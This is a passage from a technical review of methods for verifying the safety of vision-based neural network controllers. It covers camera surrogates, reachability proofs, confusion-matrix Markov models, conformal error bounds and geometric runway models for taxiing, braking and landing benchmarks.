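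A cell can be falsified even if the controller has no fault, because the car may start too close to stop in time. Full braking in the benchmark slows the car by 7.93 m/s², so stopping from 30 m/s takes about 57 m. Repeating this calculation for every speed shows that no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the grid's area. Most of the 3,464 falsified cells, which make up 34.6% of the grid, therefore contain starts where a crash was unavoidable. The map of verified cells is the useful result for a driver, because it shows the distances and speeds at which the system can safely take over in the model.

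### Giving the latent numbers a meaning

The latents of a cGAN make verification harder and its result harder to interpret. Since they have no physical meaning, analysts tend to give them wide ranges, and the generator then produces many images that the camera never would. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* removes the latents by replacing the camera with a deterministic world model, a network that generates exactly one image for each state.

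The training loss gives more weight to pixels that have more effect on the controller's action. To measure this effect, the researchers cover one patch of a real image at a time and record how much the action changes. The loss also penalises differences between the controller's actions on the generated and the real image. They tested the model on a braking task in the driving simulator CARLA and on three standard control problems, but not on taxiing. With the same verifier, bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a cGAN.

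Part of that gain comes from leaving out variation. A model that generates one image per state cannot represent the same road at both noon and dusk, so a proof based on it does not cover changes in light or weather. The improvement in fidelity was also small on the braking task. The car's trajectory deviated from the one with real images by an average of 4.45% of the state range with the deterministic model, compared with 5.26% with the cGAN. The researchers also found that with a very high weight on the penalty for the controller's actions, the surrogate fits the given controller rather than the camera.

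Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation but tie it to physical conditions, using a surrogate they call a stochastic world model. For the colour version of the braking benchmark, its only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. The vehicle's state determines the layout of the image, and the latent rescales and shifts whole channels, first in the network's last internal layer and then in the image. This should work better for changes in overall brightness and colour than for shadows that move across the road as the sun sinks. The researchers trained the model on simulated CARLA drives, each with a fixed sun altitude, and did not tune it to the controller. It has fewer than 30,000 parameters and takes about 30 seconds to train.

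A proof over this latent covers any sun altitude in the stated range, for the scene the model has learned. People can understand this condition, include it in the system's ODD, and collect test images at a chosen altitude to check whether the surrogate reproduces them correctly. A cGAN latent value such as 0.8 can't be interpreted, specified or checked in this way.

The verifier lets the latent take a new value at every step, so the modelled sun can move from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second. Verified cells remain safe under constant light as well. But a sequence of sun altitudes that never occurs could in principle falsify a cell.

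### Colour images and attention layers

Akinwande and colleagues replaced the camera with the stochastic world model and, for colour images at 20 Hz, verified 4,677 of the 10,000 cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825 cells. They estimate that a complete analysis would need about 3,600 GPU-hours, based on the grey-image run, where the last fifth of the cells took most of the time.

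These are the first verification results for the colour benchmark at 20 Hz, though Akinwande and colleagues describe them as the first for the benchmark as a whole. Cai and colleagues had already verified 5,707 cells at 10 Hz, with 7.8% left unresolved. Their version used attention layers, which let a network relate distant parts of an image, in both the generator and the perception network. At 20 Hz, the verification problem for that generator needed more memory than Akinwande and colleagues' H100 processor had.

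The 2026 colour result also relies on a simpler, convolutional perception network. To measure how much attention layers slow verification, the researchers gave three perception networks 10 GPU-hours each on the same block of cells, and let any that finished early continue with other cells. The convolutional network, with 98,000 parameters, yielded 120 verified cells. An attention network of similar size yielded 55, and one of the original size, with 1.73 million parameters, yielded only 10. Yet the largest network was by far the most accurate, with an average distance error of 17 cm against 38 cm for the other two. A developer who wants a proof in a reasonable amount of computing time may therefore have to accept less accurate perception.

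### Images the generator cannot draw

All these proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. If the generator produces too many images, the proof may fail, and someone will look for the cause. But if it omits an image that confuses the perception network, such as one with a patch of glare, the proof can succeed and the error can go unnoticed.

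Katz and colleagues tried to measure how much their generator leaves out. For each training image, they searched all the latent values for the closest image the generator can draw at the same state. Turning one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. The worst match was for an image near the edge of the state space, where the generator drew the runway's edge line at a slightly different angle. The same test revealed the problem in the generator with mode collapse, whose worst match lacked large parts of the centreline dashes. The test only covers variation within the training set, which came from 200 m of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

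Akinwande and colleagues compared generators on separate test images. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) for pixel values between 0 and 1, and the structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and falls as shapes and edges get lost.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, grey | cGAN of Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
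| Taxiing, grey | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | cGAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

If anything, the taxiing comparison is unfair to the world model, because the cGAN's training data included the test images. The braking comparison may favour the world models, because their training data came from the same set of simulated drives as the test images, while the training data for the two GANs are unpublished. The colour world model also received the true sun altitude for each test image, whereas the GANs' latents were set to the middle of their range.

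Grey-image braking is the only benchmark on which every cell has an answer, but that result uses the generator with the lowest structural similarity in the table. The GANs for this task reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose its structure. The 6,536 verified cells are therefore strong evidence about the verification procedure, but much weaker evidence about how a car with a camera would behave.

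A proof depends on the worst case, which can be bad even when the averages are good. Pixel errors are also an indirect measure, since a large error in the sky may not affect the distance estimate while a small one at the obstacle's edge could. Both teams also compared the perception network's estimates on real and generated images, which is more relevant to safety but still covers only the images tested. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images. Physical latents make it clear which conditions a proof is meant to cover, but they don't guarantee that the images generated for those conditions are right.

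*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) combines reachability analysis with images from a simulator instead of a learned generator. It numerically approximates the set of states from which the vehicle will fail, then uses that set to find the images that cause the failures. The method is suited to finding faults, but it doesn't provide a bound over every image the camera might produce.

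### Training a controller to be verifiable

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that for every state and environment, some setting of the latents makes the generator produce an image within a distance ε of the real camera image. If a verifier allows for an extra error of ε around every generated image, its reachable set also contains every state the real vehicle can reach.

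Checking all starting states in this way is slow, so they check a random sample. For each sampled start, the verifier considers all latent values and tries to prove that the vehicle stays safe for K steps. If it succeeds for V of N starts, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start from the same distribution is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst case over images but is only probabilistic over starting states. With the 2,000 starts that Ma and colleagues used, the subtracted margin is about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so even if all 2,000 proofs succeed, the formula guarantees safety for only 97% of starts. An exact binomial calculation would give about 99.85% in that case.

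They mainly aim to train controllers for which such proofs succeed more often. Training begins with a network that imitates a conventional controller. Further training penalises both departures from this network and wide bounds, which the verifier computes, on the vehicle's future distance from the centreline. The program stores the starts that are hardest to verify and trains on them more often, while gradually increasing K.

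The researchers tested the method in X-Plane, in CARLA and on a physical model car. In the X-Plane experiment, the aircraft moves at a constant ground speed and steers with its nose wheel, so the task is taxiing, although the abstract calls it landing. The CARLA task is lane following. In all three settings, Ma and colleagues report higher lower bounds on the probability of safety than three earlier methods achieved, with broadly similar driving performance. The images were again grey and only 8 × 16 pixels.

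The model car, a one-tenth-scale F1Tenth racing car, used a front camera to follow lanes in a miniature city. The team took 400 photographs there, labelled each by hand with the car's position and heading, and used them to adapt the generator from CARLA. Driving the car tests whether the controller works with a real camera. But the safety bound still comes from generated images and holds for the real car only if ε is large enough, and Ma and colleagues report no measured value for ε. Estimating it would require taking new photographs in the miniature city and searching for the closest image the generator can produce to each one, as Katz and colleagues did for their runway. The largest distance found would be only a lower limit on ε, because the assumption covers every image the camera could take.

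## Taxiing and model-car driving: putting a probability on perception error

A worst-case proof treats an error that occurs once in a million frames the same as one that occurs in every other frame. If a network's rare errors are large enough to steer the vehicle off course, the proof fails and doesn't show how likely that outcome is. The alternative is to measure how often each error occurs and compute a probability of failure.

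Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network from an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The task resembles the taxiing benchmark, but TaxiNet is much larger than the benchmark's network, with 24 layers and an input of 360 × 200 pixel colour images, or 216,000 numbers. To find these probabilities, the researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its mistakes, without modelling the camera or analysing the network's layers.

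### From a confusion matrix to a Markov model

The method needs a finite number of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into five position classes, each 3.2 m wide, covering 8 m on either side of the centreline. They divide heading into three classes of about 23° each, covering angles up to 35° either way. The aircraft fails if it exceeds either limit.

A confusion matrix counts how often the network reports each class when the true class is known. This is the matrix for heading, with negative angles called left and positive angles right:

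| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages in each row become probabilities in a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. At each step, the model draws a report from the row for the true heading. The controller picks an action from this report, and the dynamics give the next state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability that the aircraft ever reaches a failure state. The size of the Markov model depends on the number of classes, so a network with a billion parameters would be no harder to analyse than a small one with the same classes.

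A simplified version that tracks only heading shows how the errors combine. The controller holds the heading when the network outputs "straight", turns the aircraft one class to the right when the output is "left", and turns it one class to the left when the output is "right". This aircraft never fails if perception is perfect, but with TaxiNet's matrix, an aircraft that starts straight has a 30.4% chance of turning right by mistake. Once it points right, it has a 10.7% chance of turning further right, beyond the limit. The probability of failure within two steps is 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%. Repeating the calculation gives about 28% within 10 steps and 50% within 20.

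TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 70% of the images, but this accuracy doesn't determine the risk. Its most common mistake, classifying a straight heading as "left", can't cause a failure on its own. In this example, every failure ends with TaxiNet classifying a right heading as "left", a mistake it made on only 211 of the 11,108 images.

The full model also includes position. For simplicity, Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the position and heading errors as independent, though they note that a joint matrix would be more precise. The model gives every state in a class the same error probabilities, whether the aircraft is on the centreline or 1.5 m away.

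### Confidence intervals and run-time guards

The percentages are estimates from a finite sample. For 211 mistakes in 1,972 images, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.3% to 12.1%. The zero in the matrix is also uncertain, because a mistake with a true rate of 0.14% would have a 5% chance of never appearing in 2,101 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore use methods for Markov models with uncertain probabilities, which produce a confidence interval for the probability of failure. This interval accounts for the limited number of images, but not for the possibility that they are unrepresentative of what the system will see in operation.

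The researchers also add a run-time guard, which rejects images that the network is likely to get wrong. To build it, they extract logical rules that link neuron activity in TaxiNet to its mistakes. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it aborts or switches to a fail-safe mode. The researchers then replace the original confusion matrix with one built only from images that pass. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the guard makes the system safer.

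The guard also stops the aircraft when nothing is wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. If each new image had an independent 17.9% chance of failing, three failures in a row would occur at 0.6% of steps, and the chance of at least one abort in 100 steps would be 44%. Allowing five attempts would reduce that to about 2%. But a second picture taken a moment later is likely to contain the same shadow or glare, so extra attempts help less than they would if failures were independent.

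### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

Păsăreanu, Mangal and others also developed a method without probabilities, which Mitra and colleagues describe in their survey. It assumes that the network may report any class in any state, and computes which sequences of reports would keep the aircraft safe. The result is the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees safety, so every network that would keep the aircraft safe satisfies it.

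In the heading example, each "left" report turns the aircraft one class to the right, and each "right" report turns it one class to the left. An aircraft that starts straight stays safe if and only if the running counts of "left" and "right" reports never differ by more than one. For example, it stays safe through "left, right, right" but not through "left, straight, left". With the probabilities in TaxiNet's matrix, the network satisfies this condition for 10 steps about 72% of the time.

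A monitor on the aircraft can check this condition without knowing the true heading, because the condition refers only to the network's reports. Checking a perception contract, by contrast, requires the true state. However, the example relies on knowing that the aircraft started straight. If it could start in any of the three heading classes, neither "left" nor "right" would be a safe first report for every start. The only sequences left would consist entirely of "straight", so the aircraft would never correct its course.

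According to Mitra and colleagues, the method can also produce conditions that relate the true state to the estimate. Developers can use these conditions as requirements when training and testing a network.

### When the light changes during a run

A single confusion matrix combines results from all the conditions in the data set. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. TaxiNet nearly always recognised a centred, straight aircraft in the bright images, but in the dark ones it reported such an aircraft as centred but turned left in 621 cases and correctly in only 499.

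Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate Markov model for each condition. A scenario is one condition lasting a fixed number of steps, here 20. For every starting state, PRISM computes the probability of failing during the scenario and the probability of ending in each safe state. These probabilities form a matrix, and multiplying the matrices for successive scenarios gives the probabilities for the whole sequence. The matrices for the taxiing study took 80 seconds to compute on a laptop, and analyzing any sequence of light and dark then takes little extra computation.

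The table shows the worst-case probability of failure over two scenarios, or 40 steps. Each starting condition holds with at least 90% probability, and the calculation places the remaining starts wherever failure is most likely.

| Light | Start centred and straight | Start within 4.8 m of the centreline | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
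| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Single matrix for all images | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The last row corresponds to the earlier single-matrix method, which in effect draws the light at random at every step. Its 30.7% is a reasonable average. TaxiNet's accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images are bright, and if that share of runs took place in constant bright light and the rest in constant darkness, about 33% of runs would fail. But the average doesn't show that the system is about 18 times more likely to fail in constant darkness than in constant bright light. An operator who knew this could restrict the system to daylight.

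For starts within 4.8 m of the centreline at any heading, failure is much more likely if the dark period comes first, probably because an aircraft that starts with a poor heading then has to correct it in the dark.

An operator may not know the order or number of scenarios in advance. Watson and colleagues provide a rule for this case. Suppose a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states has two properties. From any start that satisfies φ, every scenario fails with probability at most ε, and if the aircraft survives, its new state probabilities satisfy φ again. Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

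1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For arbitrary sequences of bright and dark, the researchers found a suitable φ with ε = 0.306. The bound is 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five, which is too high to be useful in practice. In constant bright light, ε can be as low as 0.01, and the bound for ten scenarios (200 steps) is 9.6%.

Watson and colleagues also applied the method to an idealised model of an F1Tenth racing car that senses the track with LiDAR, a laser range sensor, instead of a camera. From a good start, the car's worst-case failure probability was 6.9% over four right turns but 33.8% over four left turns. They advise caution about the absolute numbers in both studies because the models are highly simplified.

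### An error bound for a whole run

A Markov model requires a probability for each kind of error in each state, whereas state-dependent conformal prediction requires only a limit on the error in each part of the state space. The limits are chosen so that they all hold throughout a run with, say, 95% probability. A reachable set computed from them then contains the system's trajectory with at least that probability.

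Waite and colleagues divide the state space into M regions. For each calibration run, they record the largest perception error in each region, then apply conformal prediction to these maxima to set an error limit for each region. They divide the permitted failure probability of 5% equally among the regions. With seven regions and 1,500 calibration runs, a region's limit is the 1,491st smallest of its maxima. The probability that at least one region's limit fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, or 5%.

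Finite limits for seven regions require at least 139 calibration runs, compared with 1,799 for separate limits at 90 time steps. Using only the largest error from each run also removes the need to assume that errors in successive frames are independent, because a run in which the network is wrong for 50 frames in a row counts once.

The choice of regions affects the size of the reachable set. Waite and colleagues search for good boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. It favours tight limits in regions the vehicle visits often and early in the run, because early errors have more time to grow. They choose the boundaries using different runs from those used to set the limits.

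Geng and colleagues extended the method to regions in several dimensions and let the algorithm divide the 5% unequally. The algorithm can lower the limit for a region with occasional very large errors by giving it a larger share. It can take that share from regions where errors are always small, because a stricter confidence level hardly raises their limits.

A tool called Verisig then computes the reachable set, adding the region's error limit to the estimate at each step. When the set crosses a region boundary, Verisig computes a separate branch for each region, and the number of branches can grow quickly. The first version of the method discards a branch if another branch contains it. The later version also merges similar branches into one larger set, which saves time but makes the result less precise.

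### Mountain Car and a model racing car

Waite and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must first roll up the hill on its left to gain enough speed to climb the one on its right. A network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image, while the controller receives the true speed. The images contained blur that the training images lacked, and the resulting errors varied strongly with the car's position.

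The table gives the largest reachable set over 90 steps, at 95% confidence, for regions of equal size and for regions chosen by the best version of the genetic algorithm.

| Regions | Largest set, equal regions | Largest set, optimised regions | Average time, optimised regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 2,261 s |
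| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 | 2,729 s |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 3,323 s |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

An earlier method with limits that vary over time gave a largest set of 0.225 in 1,044 seconds. Using seven optimised regions halved that size but took five times as long. With equal regions, adding more didn't always help, because a badly placed boundary can put accurate and inaccurate positions in the same region.

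The 95% guarantee applies to starting positions drawn from the whole calibration range, −0.55 to −0.45. The sets in the table begin in the middle fifth of that range. If all the failures started there, the guarantee for that fifth alone would be only 75%. Waite and colleagues also computed sets for the full range, which avoids this problem, and the state-dependent sets were smaller than the time-based ones at every step.

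Geng and colleagues added a one-tenth-scale racing car with a conventional controller and a network that processes LiDAR data. On both tasks, they report significantly smaller reachable sets than with time-based limits. The racing car shows that the method can handle two-dimensional regions, but it provides no evidence about cameras because its network uses LiDAR.

### Simpler controllers and shields

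These conformal limits require a network that estimates a physical quantity. For controllers that turn an image directly into a command, Geng, Ruchkin and others (2023) train one or more small networks to imitate the controller using only the vehicle's state, then use conformal prediction to bound the difference between the small networks and the original controller. A verifier computes the reachable set for the small networks and enlarges it by this bound. The guarantee is again statistical, and it gets weaker if no small network can imitate the original closely.

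Conformal shielding, which a group including Păsăreanu and Mangal proposed in 2025, acts while the vehicle is moving. Conformal prediction turns each report into a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen probability. The shield then allows only actions that are safe for every class in the set. If the set for the taxiing aircraft is "straight or right", the shield forbids a right turn, because an aircraft that already points right would exceed the limit. The chosen probability applies to each frame, not to a whole run.

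### Runs of errors and unfamiliar conditions

The confusion-matrix method assumes that errors in successive frames are independent given the true state. In the heading example, failure in two steps required a "left" report when the aircraft was pointing straight and another when it was pointing right. Multiplying the two probabilities gave 3.3%. But if the same shadow causes both mistakes, the second will often follow the first. The same confusion matrix is compatible with any two-step failure probability from 0 to 10.7%, depending on how the errors cluster. More test images would not narrow this range, because the matrix doesn't show which errors occur together.

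Using separate scenarios removes the dependence between frames that comes from a known condition, such as darkness. Shadows or worn paint can still cause consecutive errors within the bright scenario. The weakest-assumption method covers any pattern of consecutive errors because it allows any sequence of reports, but it doesn't give a probability that the network will satisfy the assumption. Conformal limits for a whole run give a probability and allow any dependence between frames.

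They may not hold if conditions change between calibration and use. Suppose 5% of the calibration runs were at dusk. A 95% limit could fail on every dusk run and still be valid for new runs drawn from the same mixture. If the vehicle later drove only at dusk, that limit would fail every time. The confusion-matrix method has the same weakness, and Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume a fixed distribution of images.

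Waite and colleagues avoid a similar problem with changed controllers by calibrating with the controller they verify, and they leave other controllers to future work. In their Mountain Car experiment, the network was not trained on blurred images, but the conformal limits were calibrated on them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can measure the effect of a known disturbance, but it doesn't test disturbances that appear only after calibration.

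## Landing with a geometric model of the runway and camera

A learned image generator, like those in the taxiing proofs, may fail to produce an image that the real camera would take. For landing, *NNLander-VeriF* builds a camera model whose weights come from geometry instead of training data. This is possible because a runway is flat and has known dimensions, so perspective determines where its edges appear from any position.

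### From position to pixel

The model is a pinhole camera, in which all light passes in straight lines through a single point. Take a point on the runway X metres to the right of the centreline and Z metres beyond the threshold. Its place in the image is

column = u₀ + F (X + x) / (Z cos θ + z)

row = v₀ − F (Z sin θ + y) / (Z cos θ + z)

Here z is the aircraft's distance from the threshold, y its height, x its offset to the left of the centreline and θ its pitch angle. The image centre is (u₀, v₀), F is the focal length in pixels, and rows are numbered upwards from the bottom. Rounding both numbers down gives the pixel.

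Suppose the image has 16 × 16 pixels and F = 16. A level aircraft is on the centreline, 400 m from the threshold and 100 m up. The runway is 40 m wide, so its near left corner has X = −20 and Z = 0. This corner appears at column 8 − 16 × 20/400 = 7.2 and row 8 − 16 × 100/400 = 4, so it falls in pixel (7, 4). The near right corner, at column 8.8, falls in pixel (8, 4).

At this distance the threshold is 1.6 pixels wide. The image stays the same if the aircraft moves up to 5 m to either side, so no method could recover its sideways position from this image more precisely than that.

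### A camera made of ReLUs

Many neural network verifiers work on networks of ReLUs, units that output max(x, 0). These networks can only compute piecewise linear functions, but projecting the runway onto the image involves a division. The researchers therefore describe the aircraft's state by the unrounded pixel coordinates of the ends of a runway edge line, instead of by metres and angles. The division then happens in the change of coordinates, outside the network.

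The network still has to compute which pixels each runway line crosses. For each of a pixel's four edges, it checks whether the edge's endpoints lie on opposite sides of the runway line, and whether the runway line's endpoints lie on opposite sides of the edge. If both are true, the two cross and the network turns the pixel on.

Each check compares the signs of two linear expressions. One of them needs a product of coordinates, which the researchers supply as an extra input. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0), so ReLUs can do the whole calculation. This takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 34,816 for both runway edges at 16 × 16 pixels. A 640 × 480 image would need about 42 million.

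This network needs no training and produces exactly the same images as the pinhole camera. The landing controller is a second network, with two layers of 128 units, trained by imitation to turn an image into a pitch rate. The researchers join the two into a single network that maps the aircraft's state directly to a command.

### From a landing to robustness queries

The researchers divide the new state space into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, each one pixel wide. They first assume that the controller's commands within a cell differ from the command at its centre by at most μ. They then use this assumption and a bound on the aircraft's motion to work out every cell the aircraft could enter next. These transitions form a finite graph, and a logic solver checks whether its paths of up to 20 steps meet the requirement.

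They repeat this with larger values of μ until the requirement fails, and keep the largest value that worked. A neural network verifier then checks, for each cell, whether the command stays within μ of the command at the cell's centre for every state in the cell. This is ordinary robustness verification, except that the neighbourhood consists of aircraft positions instead of arbitrary pixel changes. If every cell passes, the closed loop meets the requirement over those 20 steps, but if any cell fails, the result is inconclusive.

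The safety requirement is that no path in the graph enters an unsafe cell. The researchers also formulate liveness requirements, under which every path must eventually reach a goal, such as zero height with zero pitch, but they test only a safety requirement. Rounding to whole cells makes liveness harder to prove, because the graph may contain a path that stays in one cell forever while the real aircraft would move on. The same kind of rounding made one-step analysis fail in the braking benchmark.

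### What the landing example covers

In the example, the aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s and updates its command every 0.1 s. It always points along the runway, and the state consists of its distance, height and pitch. It must avoid a state with a distance of 800 m, a height of 200 m and a pitch of 1 radian (57°).

Building and checking the graph took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each value of μ, and the largest value that worked was 1.1 radians per second. The verifier, PeregriNN, then averaged 76 seconds per cell, so the whole grid would take about 86 hours. The researchers conclude that the controller is safe, but they don't state what share of the cells they checked. Their timing plots cover 100 random cells and cells 1 to 500, at most 15% of the grid.

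This requirement is much weaker than requiring a safe landing. Twenty steps are 2 seconds of flight, but the sample landing in the paper lasts about 1,000 steps. The proof also doesn't cover sideways position, so it cannot show that the aircraft touches down on the runway.

The model also treats pitch inconsistently. In the projection equations, θ has no effect on the near corners, where Z = 0, but in the image from a camera fixed to an aircraft, those corners would move up or down whenever the nose did. The projection equations are correct if x, y and z are distances along the camera's axes. However, the equations of motion use distance along the runway and height above it, which match the distances along the camera's axes only when the aircraft is level.

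The example is best read as a demonstration of the method. The method's main advantage is that each query covers every position in a cell, without sampling or a learned generator. The stated limitations are that the model omits image noise and that the amount of computation grows with the number of pixels.

### Removing everything that isn't runway

Besides the runway, a real image contains taxiways, buildings and fields. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, model the image as a picture of the runway plus clutter, and remove the clutter before a network estimates the aircraft's position.

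Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the possible states into boxes and work out in advance which pixels the runway could occupy from anywhere in each box. These pixels form a mask for the box. In the earlier example, suppose the level aircraft is 380 to 420 m out, 90 to 110 m up and no more than 5 m off the centreline. The near left corner must then fall in column 6 or 7 and row 3 or 4. Checking the extremes is enough, because the row always rises with distance and falls with height. They use a more general form of this property, called mixed monotonicity, to bound the whole image.

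During the approach, the software applies each mask to the camera image and deletes everything outside the mask. It then tests whether the remaining pixels form lines at angles and positions that are possible for that box. This identifies the box that contains the aircraft. A conventionally trained network estimates the state from the cleaned image. The system uses this estimate if it lies inside the box, and the centre of the box otherwise.

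The size of the box limits the error in both cases. If the box is 20 m long in some direction, an accepted estimate can be wrong by up to 20 m in that direction, while the fallback, the centre of the box, can be wrong by at most 10 m. The fallback therefore has a smaller worst-case error than the network's estimate, though the network is presumably more accurate on average.

The guarantee requires that no clutter touches the pixels in the correct mask, and that no clutter looks like a runway seen from another box. A parallel runway could violate the second condition. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that such confusion becomes less likely as the target's shape becomes more complex. They tested the method on data from event-based cameras, whose pixels record changes in brightness and so mainly detect edges.

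### A bound on the pose error

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the approach to all six numbers of a camera's pose, three for position and three for orientation. The target can be any flat object made of polygons, such as a road sign or a set of runway markings. A geometric generative model, again with weights that come from geometry, draws the target as seen from a given pose. The researchers train a second network, the encoder, on these images to recover the pose.

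They then test the encoder on a grid of poses and prove that its error at any pose in the region is at most

(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the image can change with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate can change with the image. The greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image is δ. Every pose is close to a tested one, so its image and estimate must also be close to those of the tested pose.

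The table shows the results for a sign that warns of slow vehicles and for a small copy of standard runway markings.

| Target | Distance from camera | Poses tested | Largest position error on grid | Position bound | Angle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, 36 × 41 cm | 0.35–1.5 m | 1.58 million | 37.5 cm | 43.4 cm | 21.8° |
| Runway markings, 30 × 10 cm | 1.2–4.0 m | 5.83 million | 196.3 cm | 203.3 cm | 31.5° |

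The bound for the runway markings is too loose to be useful. An estimator that ignored the image and always reported the middle of the region would be off by at most 1.64 m. The encoder's error is usually well below its bound, with a median of 12.8 cm on 10,000 test poses, but the bound has to cover the worst case.

Santa Cruz and colleagues set L₁ to 1, which is too low. That value would mean that moving the camera by 1 mm changes at most one pixel. But with their camera half a metre from the sign, moving it 1 mm sideways shifts the picture by about one pixel and flips roughly 800 pixels along the sign's edges.

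The published numbers also conflict with each other. For the sign, L₁L₂ is 0.165, so the estimates for two positions 1 m apart can differ by at most 16.5 cm. The two errors must then add up to at least 83.5 cm, so at least one of them is about 42 cm or more. The region contains pairs of positions 1 m apart, yet the largest error on the grid is 37.5 cm. The true product must therefore be larger than 0.165, which would make the theorem's bound larger too.

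The researchers also set δ to zero because no two poses on their grid gave the same image. But they explain that poses that differ by less than a pixel can look identical, so the true δ is greater than zero. This error probably matters less than the problem with L₁.

On the sign, the best of five classical methods that calculate the pose from matched points on the target had a median position error of 3.7 mm, compared with 57.3 mm for the encoder. However, that method produced a usable pose for only 83.7% of the images, and its orientation was wrong by as much as 66°. The encoder produced a pose for every image, and its orientation error never exceeded 11.5° in these tests.

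### Tests with a real camera

Both the grid and the comparison used images from the geometric model. To check the model, Santa Cruz and colleagues photographed the sign with an event-based camera while a motion-capture system recorded the true pose. The corners in the generated images were up to about 3 pixels from their true positions at full resolution and less than 1 pixel away at low resolution.

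The researchers also recorded 1,320 frames of the runway markings among other objects. As in the 2023 method, masks removed the other objects before the encoder estimated the pose. The researchers show 12 of the frames, and the errors in all 12 are within the certified bounds. The test region spanned only 20 cm in height, 20 cm in distance and 11° in pitch, with no sideways offset. If the 2.03 m bound from the synthetic test applied here, any position estimate inside the region would have met it.

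The camera's output also needed several processing steps. The software collected brightness changes into 100 ms frames, averaged ten of them, converted the result to black and white and deleted small specks. If the ten frames don't overlap, each averaged image covers one second, during which the aircraft in the landing example would travel 25 m.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, avoid the encoder and its constants. They divide the possible poses into boxes and, for each box, compute an image containing every pixel the target could occupy. Given a photograph, the program discards the boxes that could not have produced it, then uses the positions of the target's corners to narrow the remaining ones. The resulting set of poses must include the true one if the assumptions about the camera and noise hold. The researchers report tight sets on synthetic images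 and on noisy real ones. The method requires a lot of preparation because dividing each of the six pose variables into just ten intervals gives a million boxes.

### Scenes with several moving parts

The models so far describe one rigid target. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, handle scenes in which several objects move in different ways. They cut a reference image into objects, each of which rotates or shifts depending on the vehicle's state. They use a tool called DeepG to bound every pixel of each object above and below by linear functions of that movement. They then combine these bounds into bounds for the whole image, and pass them through the controller and the dynamics to obtain a reachable set.

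The tests used three standard control problems: a single pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a two-link arm called Acrobot. The controllers read colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. The table shows how long it took to bound the image.

| Task | 10 × 10 | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| Pole on a cart | 2.48 s | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
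| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

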